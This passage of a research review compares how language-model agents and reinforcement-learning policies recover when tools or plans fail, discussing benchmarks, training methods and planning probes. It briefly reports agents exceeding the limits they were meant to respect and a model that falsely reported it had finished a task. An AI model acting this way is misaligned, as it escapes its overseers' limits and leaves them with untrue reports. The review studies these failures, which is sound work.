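Under the standard prompt, when a fault was visible and permanent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered in 68% of runs on C2 tasks and 38% on C3 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 50% and 23%. Without a fault, each model did about equally well on both kinds of task, so the C3 tasks were not harder in general. A model can often swap one tool for another by matching their descriptions. To use a different series of tools, it has to work out what each one must supply to the next, which these models could do, but not reliably. Means-end reasoning should help most with this kind of change.

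### The effect of a warning

The warning mentioned that tools may fail and that different combinations of tools might do the same job. It also instructed the agent to check whether the returned data made sense and to stop if no approach could work. Its sample answer described a task that the agent had abandoned "after retry and no other alternative approaches exist", which is nearly the whole fixed rule.

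The standard prompt required the agent to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping. With that prompt, every model succeeded on fewer than 10% of the C1 tasks where a visible permanent fault made stopping the right response. The models may have failed partly because they were following the prompt. With the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 9% to 60% on these tasks, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 only rose from 6% to 21%.

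Claude's gain on visible temporary errors was larger, and its score on them nearly matched its score when nothing went wrong. It could evidently retry, but often didn't under the standard prompt.

GPT-5.5 responded more strangely to the warning. Its recovery rate rose from about 19% to 86% on C1 tasks with a visible permanent fault, but fell from 11% to 5% on C3 tasks with the same kind of fault, where another route was open. The warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 more likely to stop, whether or not another route remained. Similarly, in Woo and colleagues' tests of small models, a new error format changed how readily a model called a tool again more than it improved the model's judgment.

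Zhu and colleagues also report that recovery improves more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery. Because the sample is small and the models were trained differently, this is at most weak evidence that larger models will not automatically get better at recovery.

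### Replacing a broken tool

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, looked only at the agent's next action after a failure. In 300 cases, they replaced an important tool's output with an error and added a substitute to the list of tools. They sorted the responses into five categories: using the substitute, using some other tool, retrying the failed tool, refusing to act, and anything else.

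In a separate test, the researchers removed a necessary tool before the model made its plan, so the right answer was to decline the task. The last column of the table shows how often each model declined.

| Model | Replace | Alter | Retry | Refuse or other | Declined when a necessary tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0% | 18.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.7% | 16.7% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 7% |
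| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7% | 14.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 0.7% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 28.3% | 24.3% | 3.0% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 46.3% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 30% |

Of the 12 models that Sun and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash retried most often, in only about a quarter of cases. This counts against the idea that modern agents recover mainly by repeating the failed step, at least when the list includes a ready substitute. Listing a substitute makes the task easier than ToolMaze's C3 tasks, since the model only has to identify it.

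Sun and colleagues treat replacement as the best response, but a single retry is often reasonable when an error could be temporary. Changing route may also be sensible if the other tool leads to the same result. The shares show what models tend to do, but are less reliable for ranking how well they choose.

A model that is good at switching tools may still fail to notice when no route exists. Qwen3-VL-235B chose the substitute almost as often as any other model, yet it declined only 7 of the 100 tasks that lacked a necessary tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much worse at switching but declined 72. An agent that checked whether its actions could lead to the goal should do well on both tests. However, in the missing-tool test the model is asked for a whole plan before anything has failed, and a model trained to always offer a plan might do badly for that reason alone.

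### Recovery strategies in office software

In both of these benchmarks, the experimenters decide what goes wrong. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) instead recorded how nine models dealt with their own mistakes. The models wrote code to carry out 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. A run passed only if it made the required changes to the stored data and no others.

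Gemini 3 Flash, also one of the tested models, labelled the recovery strategies in the records. It used 13 labels plus one for anything else. The table shows the share of runs with each strategy, among the 3,625 runs where the agent tried at least one. The last column counts the models that scored higher in runs with the strategy than in runs without it.

| Strategy | Share of runs | Models that scored higher with it |
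|---|---|---|
| Break the task into steps | 86.8% | 7 of 9 |
| Look up the correct value | 79.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Retry with changes | 49.8% | 2 of 9 |
| Study the error message | 46.3% | 1 of 9 |
| Check prerequisites | 46.3% | 8 of 9 |
| Change approach | 40.8% | 1 of 9 |
| Backtrack | 20.0% | 3 of 9 |
| Repeat the action unchanged | 12.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Skip the step and continue | 11.1% | 1 of 9 |
| Switch tools | 7.6% | 1 of 9 |
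| Use a fallback | 7.4% | 0 of 9 |
| Wait and retry | 0.3% | too rare to compare |

Agents repeated an action unchanged in about one run in eight. The rate was 41% for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model, and 3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the strongest. In eight of the models, runs with unchanged repeats scored 11 to 36 points lower than runs without them. In Pysklo and colleagues' table, gpt-oss-120b scored a negligible 0.8 points higher in runs with repeats, although they write that repeats are associated with poor results in every model.

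Switching tools and changing approach also went with lower scores in eight of the nine models in the table, but this does not show that flexibility hurts performance. Agents change approach mostly when they are already in trouble, and hard tasks produce both more changes and lower scores. Pysklo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their results associations. The same caution applies to unchanged repeats, though there is a separate reason to expect those to be harmful, since an identical request to a working service usually gets an identical answer.

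Looking up a value and checking prerequisites were the two strategies most consistently associated with higher scores. Both involve finding out what a step requires, so the association is what we would expect if agents recovered by meeting unmet preconditions. But careful models may use these strategies on every task, including tasks where they would have succeeded anyway.

One of the printed runs shows how much a model's knowledge matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organize files into a "hub", a feature that Box opened to outside programs only in July 2025. Without documentation, the model tried an older feature called collections, got empty replies and reported that it had finished, although it could have said that it was stuck. With the documentation, it found the right commands and completed the task.

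### Tests that change the goal

All three benchmarks change the means available to the agent and leave the value of the goal alone.

Everitt and colleagues list devaluation among the tests psychologists use on people, but none of their own tasks includes it. In the task closest to a test of recovery, the model has to build two block towers of similar height. One in five of its actions turns into a random one, and it sometimes receives an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The model therefore has to notice and repair unwanted changes while ignoring the distraction.

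Across all the tasks Everitt and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities, and prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The researchers excluded runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but they are the ones in which an agent is most likely to be stuck repeating itself.

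In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) varied how much a model valued the outcome at stake. They ranked outcomes for each of seven models by having it make many choices between pairs, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its piece won, the sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which was either high or low in that model's own ranking. Other language models compared the piece written for a high-ranked outcome with the one written for a low-ranked outcome, without seeing the prize.

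The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. An explicit appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the pieces written in response to it won 76.8% of comparisons overall, so the models could have written better.

The result shows that a model's stated preferences need not act as incentives, but it does not show that the models failed a devaluation test. They had been told to write the best piece in either case, and a model that cares about following this instruction has no reason to write worse for a less attractive prize. They also had no other action to choose. The result leaves open whether the model works towards the goal its user has set.

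Prizes for harmful causes did lower the quality of the writing. Pieces written for these prizes beat pieces written with no prize in only 40.5% of comparisons, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. The models may have put in less effort because success would do harm. But developers had probably trained them to avoid these causes, so a learned aversion to the topic could have lowered the quality even if the models didn't consider the consequences.

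*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a maze experiment in which the experimenter would add a positive signal directly to the model's internal activity when it moves towards "gold" and a negative one when it moves towards "mold", with no feedback in words. The experimenter would then swap the two signals and check whether the model now goes for mold. This would test whether a model can learn from such signals and then relearn. It would not be a devaluation test, because the model would experience the new rewards before the final test.

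No published study appears to have run a full devaluation or contingency-degradation test on a language-model agent. The closest to a contingency test is Arghal and colleagues' grid, where the model sometimes fetched a key after the researchers had removed the door.

ToolMaze would be easy to adapt for both tests. After the weather tool fails, the agent could receive a message that the outdoor event has been cancelled, or it could receive the weather alert without calling a tool. In either case, the agent should stop trying to fetch the alert.

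### Persistence

Developers' incident reports from 2026 describe agents that continued a task past limits they were meant to respect. Such behavior can be dangerous whatever its cause, but it does not prove that the agents were determined to reach a goal. A loop with no stopping rule also continues, as does an agent following an instruction to finish every part of a task. Training that rewards finishing tasks and rarely rewards stopping could produce the same habit.

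Giving up early also does not clearly show that a model has little interest in finishing. On C1 tasks with a visible temporary error, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 44% of runs under ToolMaze's standard prompt and in 93% with the warning.

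## What reinforcement-learning policies do when a plan fails

The argument for means-end reasoning in language-model agents relies on a contrast with older systems: policies trained purely by reinforcement learning supposedly could not have found new means after a failure. Whether that is true depends on the kind of recovery:

- A policy can recover from a disturbance, such as a dropped block. This takes no plan and no memory, so any policy that reads the current state can do it. CLIPort, which learned by imitation, did it in the block-moving tests.
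- A policy can adapt through memory. It tries one thing, finds that it doesn't work and tries another. It needs a record of what it has tried, because the scene may look the same as before.
- A policy can find a new route after the world or the goal has changed. All its past rewards favour the old choice, so it has to choose against them.

The contrast is clearly wrong about disturbances, but for new routes it has a basis in how the simplest reinforcement-learning systems store what they learn.

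### Stored values and calculated ones

A model-free agent learns how good each action is without learning what the action leads to. The standard example is Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the state it reached, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the stored value.

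Suppose an agent stands at a fork in a mine, with a diamond worth 10 at the end of both paths. The tunnel takes two steps and the detour takes three. With γ = 0.9, the agent has learned a value of 9 for entering the tunnel and 8.1 for starting the detour. Then rocks block the end of the tunnel, out of sight of the fork, and any attempt that runs into them ends with no reward. If the agent always takes the action with the higher value and α is 0.5, this happens:

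| Attempt | Stored value of the tunnel | Stored value of the detour | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.1 | Tunnel | Fails |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | Tunnel | Fails |
| 3 | 6.75 | 8.1 | Detour | Gets the diamond |

The first failure lowers only the value of the last step in the tunnel, from 10 to 5, and leaves the fork's value unchanged. On the second attempt, the agent enters the tunnel again, and the fork's value moves halfway towards 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, to 6.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would fail six times before taking the detour.

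An agent with a model stores where each action leads and works out the values when it needs them. Once it knows about the rocks, it calculates 0 for the tunnel and 8.1 for the detour. It fails once if it discovers the rocks by running into them, and never if someone tells it about them.

The difference between model-based and model-free agents is larger when a reward loses its value. Suppose an agent has learned that chopping trees for sticks is worth 10 and mining stone is worth 6, and then learns that nobody needs sticks any more. A model-based agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its current value, gets 0 for chopping, and starts mining. A model-free agent still relies on its stored values of 10 and 6. No reward arrives during a devaluation test to correct them, so the agent keeps chopping until the test ends.

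Many modern systems adjust the policy directly. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, change the network's weights in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is the reward that followed the action, v is the reward the network had predicted and π(a) is the probability it gave the action. An action that turned out better than predicted becomes more likely. This rule also changes nothing until the agent has experienced the consequences.

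However, the agent in the example has a separate number for each situation, whereas a neural network calculates values and actions from its observations. If an agent with such a network can see the rocks from the fork, a blocked tunnel is a different input from an open one, and training on thousands of mines with rockfalls may let the agent choose the detour at once. A model-free policy might therefore find a new route without relearning anything, if it can see the change and its training has prepared it for such changes.

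### Plans inside a model-free Sokoban player

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. This makes it a good test of planning but an odd test of recovery, because the player has to notice that a plan will fail before carrying it out.

Guez and colleagues trained a network to play Sokoban without a model of the game or a search procedure. Its only unusual feature is that it passes information through its layers several times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest of three sets, compared with 84% for a system built to imagine future moves. But an ordinary image-processing network solved 92%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

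Better evidence comes from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), which found that giving the same type of network six steps to compute before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. Without this extra time, the network sometimes pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. A fixed set of reflexes would gain nothing from the extra time, because the board doesn't change while the network waits.

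Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan in its network's internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often early in the level.

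The arrows also changed as the network computed. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. That plan would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor and the agent could not have reached its other side. Within a few rounds of computation, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked.

Bush and colleagues edited the arrows to test whether they guide the agent. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the agent as never using the squares on the short route and as making its first move along the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size in random directions had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels. This is stronger evidence than we have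 for most written diagnoses, since nobody had edited the text in the early language-model agents to see whether their behaviour changed to match.

The edits to the short route continued throughout each level, so they show that the plan controls behaviour but don't show that the agent would stick to a new plan after a single edit.

The cases most relevant to recovery are in the appendix, where Bush and colleagues describe levels in which walls appear partway through and block the obvious route, or disappear and open a better one. They report that the agent still formed workable plans, although they consider these levels unlike anything in its training. They present hand-made examples rather than a success rate, but even a few are evidence against the claim that a model-free policy must relearn its values before it can change route.

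The agent has unusual advantages. It sees the whole 8-by-8 board, including any new wall, and it trained on 250 million moves of this one game. Its goal also never changed. An experimenter could devalue one of the four targets by rewarding the agent only for the other three, but the agent has no input through which it could be told of the change. Bush and colleagues also found early signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, and say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains an open question.

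### Trial and error without words

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) trained an agent called AdA to adapt through memory. AdA acts in simulated 3D worlds where objects follow invented rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. AdA receives its goal in a simple code, but the designers can hide some or all of the rules.

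AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every trial, but AdA's memory, a record of the network's own activity, carries over. Its weights stay fixed throughout. Reflexion works the same way, except that its memory is a written lesson.

In one test task, AdA has to find out which two objects to combine, and if it combines the wrong pair, they disappear. In the first trial or two, it tries different combinations until it either finds the right pair or can no longer complete the task. In later trials, it goes to the right objects more directly. With eight trials, it scored nearly as well as a version that had trained on the test tasks.

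Extra trials improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. The score counted only the reward in the last trial, so having more chances to succeed doesn't explain the improvement. An agent that retried blindly would be more likely to succeed at least once, but its last trial would on average go no better than its first. Few tests of language-model agents control for extra attempts this well.

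AdA and human players also improved at a similar pace on 30 hand-made tasks, though lag may have lowered the human scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which almost never came up in training. AdA's flexibility therefore seems to be skill at the kinds of experiment it practised in training, which drew on a pool of 25 billion tasks. The paper calls AdA's exploration "hypothesis-driven", but a learned habit of trying untested pairs would look much the same.

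During training, AdA also learns to predict rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead, so it isn't purely model-free, and the team calls the method model-based. This matters little for testing the claim that reinforcement learning could not produce flexible recovery, because AdA was still trained by reinforcement learning, without text or human demonstrations.

The rules in a task stay the same from trial to trial, so these results show that AdA can learn an unknown world, but not that it can cope when a known one changes. Changing a rule after the fifth trial would test whether it can.

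### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft seems the natural place to compare language-model agents with reinforcement-learning agents, since Voyager and DEPS both played it. Two reinforcement-learning systems have obtained diamonds in the game. OpenAI's VPT, from 2022, first learned to imitate people from online videos and then trained by reinforcement learning. DreamerV3, introduced by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2023, had no human examples. It learned a model of the game, trained inside that model, and received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond.

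DreamerV3 can look like a decisive answer to the claim about reinforcement learning, and the 0.59% that DEPS managed on the diamond task makes it more tempting. But the agents were hardly playing the same game:

| Agent | What it observes | What it can do | What it starts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Text about its inventory and surroundings | Write programs that call ready-made functions | Everything GPT-4 had read about Minecraft |
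| DEPS | Text listing its inventory and which steps worked | Choose among 262 skills | A language model and a controller trained on recorded play |
| VPT | The screen | Move a mouse and press keys | A large collection of videos of people playing |
| DreamerV3 | A small image of the screen, its inventory and its health | Move, and craft items with single commands | Nothing about Minecraft |

DreamerV3 also played a version in which blocks break faster. None of the four was scored on how it responded when a route stopped working. An agent that reaches a diamond must have got past many small setbacks, but most are disturbances, such as a missed swing or a fall into a hole. DreamerV3 uses its model to train a policy, which then acts directly on what it observes, without searching ahead during play.

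### Skilful pursuit of the wrong thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a platform game with a coin at the right end of every level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and jumped over pits on its way to the right end, often running past the coin. It had kept its skills but used them to pursue a target that had only coincided with the reward during training.

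In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need, much as GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key after Arghal and colleagues had removed the door.

A recovery test that changes only the means can show that an agent reaches some end in varied ways, but it cannot identify that end. For example, any observer who watched the platform agent get past a series of obstacles in a training level would have thought it was pursuing the coin, but the behavior alone could not establish this. To identify the end, a test has to move the supposed goal or take away its value.

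Language-model agents have one advantage over the platform agent, which is that a person can state a new goal in the prompt. The platform agent had no way to receive a new goal, but this was because of how its inputs were designed, not because it was trained with reinforcement learning. AdA is also trained with reinforcement learning, and it receives a different goal for each task.

### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

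The two kinds of agent have also become hard to contrast, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning. A well-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it for correct final answers in a required format, with no worked examples of reasoning. Its written reasoning grew longer and began to include passages where the model stopped, reconsidered a step and tried another approach. DeepSeek's researchers called one of these an "aha moment". Bush and colleagues see a similarity to their Sokoban player, which also drops a plan partway through its computation.

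This shows that a reward for the outcome alone can favour self-correction, even when nobody scores the corrections themselves. It doesn't show that the reward created self-correction, because the base model had already been trained on a great deal of text in which people check their work, and reinforcement learning may only have made an existing behaviour more common. The 2023 finding that models could not correct their reasoning unaided came from models without this reinforcement learning.

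A wrong step in a maths problem is also a narrow kind of failure, because the model has access to its whole argument and nothing outside that argument has changed. Two papers from 2026 describe training agents to recover when a tool fails.

### Learning to repair a tool call

In *ReGRPO*, Zhang and Shou (2026) took records of successful tool use and introduced errors into single steps, for instance by shifting the region of an image that the agent examines. GPT-4o then wrote the failed step, a realistic tool output for it, and a diagnosis that gave the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. The original step served as the correction.

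They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to imitate 16,552 such repairs, then continued with reinforcement learning. Its reward in the standard version is

R = success − 0.1 × C

where success is 1 or 0 and C grows with the length of the written diagnosis. A diagnosis is therefore worth writing only if it raises the chance of success by more than it costs.

The table shows the share of correct answers on two benchmarks, GTA (questions about images such as menus and receipts) and GAIA (questions that often require reading several documents).

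| Training | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful runs | 53.9% | 17.0% |
| Imitating repairs | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| Successful runs, then reinforcement learning on actions | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Repairs, then reinforcement learning with free-form diagnoses | 65.3% | 21.4% |
| Repairs, then reinforcement learning with three-part diagnoses | 67.7% | 23.4% |

On GTA, reinforcement learning without diagnoses produced most of the gain. The full method added 3.2 points, which is at most seven of the benchmark's 229 tasks. The version without diagnoses was also not trained on examples of failure and repair, so the added points reflect the combined effect of the examples and the diagnoses. The full method's advantage is larger on GAIA, where action-only training barely helped.

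A fixed rule, rather than the model, determines when to diagnose. It calls for one diagnosis and one correction if the tool reports an error or returns nothing, or if the model's confidence in its action is below its average so far in the task. The last condition should be met often, since many steps in any run will fall below the average.

In one training example, someone asks how many calories are in a smoothie, and the damaged step queries the image tool about the fruit and utensils on the table. The tool describes a chopping board, a banana and a knife. The diagnosis is that these are the wrong objects, and the corrected step queries the tool about the smoothie.

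Like every repair in the training data, this one returns to the step that had originally worked. The plan was sound except for one detail. A model can learn to make such repairs well without ever training on a case where the original plan no longer works and it must find another. If anything, it learns to act as if the original plan still works.

### Training on realistic tool faults

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of failures in *Agent-Reflex*. They ran agents on nine benchmarks, collected 24,510 error messages and sorted them into eight families. The table gives each family's share of the messages and summarizes the response the paper recommends.

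| Kind of failure | Share | Is repeating the same call sensible? |
|---|---|---|
| Server unavailable | 33.6% | Yes, a limited number of times |
| Permission refused | 17.9% | No, the agent needs authorization |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Yes, after checking whether the call took effect |
| Item not found | 10.5% | No, check the name or search for it |
| Invalid input | 10.2% | No, correct the input |
| Unspecified failure | 8.3% | Depends on the evidence |
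| Too many requests | 4.5% | Yes, after waiting |
| Network failure | 0.3% | Usually |

By this count, retrying is a sensible first response to about 53% of the errors, so an agent that often repeats a failed call may be responding well to the errors it usually encounters.

Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B in three stages:

1. They built 557 simulated services and replaced about a fifth of the tool outputs with errors. Nine language models attempted tasks there. One of the nine, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared the successful attempts with the failed ones and wrote 1,170 rules, such as to confirm which record a search has found before changing it.
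2. Qwen3-8B attempted tasks with the relevant rule in its prompt. The researchers kept the attempts that succeeded, deleted most of the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the results. In some examples it continued from the point where it had first gone wrong, in some it started the task again, and in some a simulated user corrected it.
3. The model trained by reinforcement learning, with faults in a quarter of its attempts. It also received credit for each word that became more likely when a rule was in the prompt, a method close to the one in SRPO's experiment with swapped reflections.

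Some of these examples teach the model to avoid mistakes rather than to recover from them. When the model restarts a task, the stored example contains only the task and a successful attempt. Such examples should improve performance even when nothing goes wrong, and on τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer requests, the score without added faults rose from 26.2% to 62.1%.

That improvement makes the paper's headline result harder to interpret. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds faults to two existing benchmarks, the trained model scored 29.1% and the untrained model scored 12.3%. An agent that gets better at ordinary tasks will also score higher with faults, even if it is no better at handling them, so it also matters how much of its ordinary performance it keeps when faults are added. The next table shows this for faulty tool outputs. EnvScaler is the same 8-billion-parameter model after training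 on simulated services without this method's focus on failures.

| Model | τ²-Bench: no faults → faults | Share kept | VitaBench: no faults → faults | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.2% → 14.1% | 54% | 11.4% → 3.3% | 29% |
| EnvScaler | 37.9% → 20.8% | 55% | 15.8% → 5.0% | 32% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1% → 38.4% | 62% | 17.5% → 9.4% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% → 61.0% | 75% | 53.0% → 45.0% | 85% |

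Agent-Reflex keeps a larger share of its fault-free score than EnvScaler does on both benchmarks, slightly larger on τ²-Bench and much larger on VitaBench. Training on failures therefore seems to have taught it something about handling faults, as well as making it a better agent. The shares are rough because the tests with faults also use stricter scoring, which gives no credit if the fault threw the agent off course and it succeeded by luck. GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model, keeps a larger share than any of them.

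Adding Reflexion to the untrained model raised its τ²-Bench score to 34.5% but lowered its VitaBench score to 6.8%. Dong and colleagues suggest that written self-criticism can fail here because, if a tool returned something plausible but false, nothing in the prompt contradicts the failed plan.

### Unfamiliar failures

An agent could learn the table of tool errors as a routine: wait if the server is down, fix the input if it is invalid, ask if permission is missing. This routine would be useful for handling most everyday failures, for a person as well as an agent. We can credit an agent with more than a routine only if it handles a failure that its training did not cover.

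Dong and colleagues argue that AgentNoiseBench provides such failures, because its designers chose the faults independently and inserted them differently. This argument is only partly convincing, because some of the faults arrive with an error code, as in training, and τ³-Bench, one of the nine benchmarks that supplied the training errors, belongs to the same series as τ²-Bench.

The eight families contain only obvious errors, whereas AgentNoiseBench also includes tool outputs that look normal but are incomplete or misleading. Agent-Reflex did significantly better than both the untrained model and EnvScaler on these two kinds of fault. Across all kinds, it was thrown off course in 28.5% of attempts, compared with 44.8% for EnvScaler and 56.1% for the untrained model. This is decent evidence that training on obvious errors carries over to subtler ones. However, several of the rules require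 the agent to check what a tool returned against what it asked for, and this check would catch a misleading output without any new reasoning about means.

ReGRPO's gains on GTA and GAIA also involve some transfer from manufactured mistakes to the model's own. But the overall scores don't separate failures that resemble the training data from those that don't.

Neither paper isolates the case in which the planned route permanently fails but another combination of tools would work. ToolMaze's C3 tasks do, and general-purpose models had difficulty with them. One could train an agent only on temporary faults and invalid inputs, then test it on the C3 tasks. If it improved there as well, it would have learned more than a list of responses to the failures it was trained on.

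### A fair comparison

No published study has compared language-model agents with reinforcement-learning policies on the same test under equal conditions, so we don't yet know whether language-model agents recover more flexibly when a plan fails.

The first difference is prior knowledge. GPT-4 had read that diamonds require an iron pickaxe, while DreamerV3 had to discover it. But AdA had practised on an enormous number of related puzzles, and no language model in these studies had comparable practice in its world. It is hard to give both kinds of agent the same experience, but they can be tested on rules that neither has met. XLand, AdA's training world, already uses invented rules, and GPT-4 did much worse on Mystery Blocksworld, which removes familiar names.

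The second is the action space. An agent that crafts with a single command can't fail in the ways that an agent that uses a mouse can. An agent that writes programs can also put a retry inside the program, where it won't count as a separate attempt.

Both agents should also get the same information after a failure, or the comparison will mostly measure how helpful the error messages are. Voyager's interface reported which planks were missing, while AdA saw only the scene and its reward. The language model could receive the scene as text, as long as the text doesn't explain what went wrong.

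With these matched, the mine from the worked example would make a reasonable test. Both agents would learn a short route and a long one, and the experimenter would then block the short route or make its reward worthless. The experimenter would count how many times each agent takes the old route before changing its behavior. An agent that calculates from a model of the mine should run into the rocks at most once, and should give up a worthless reward without trying it again.
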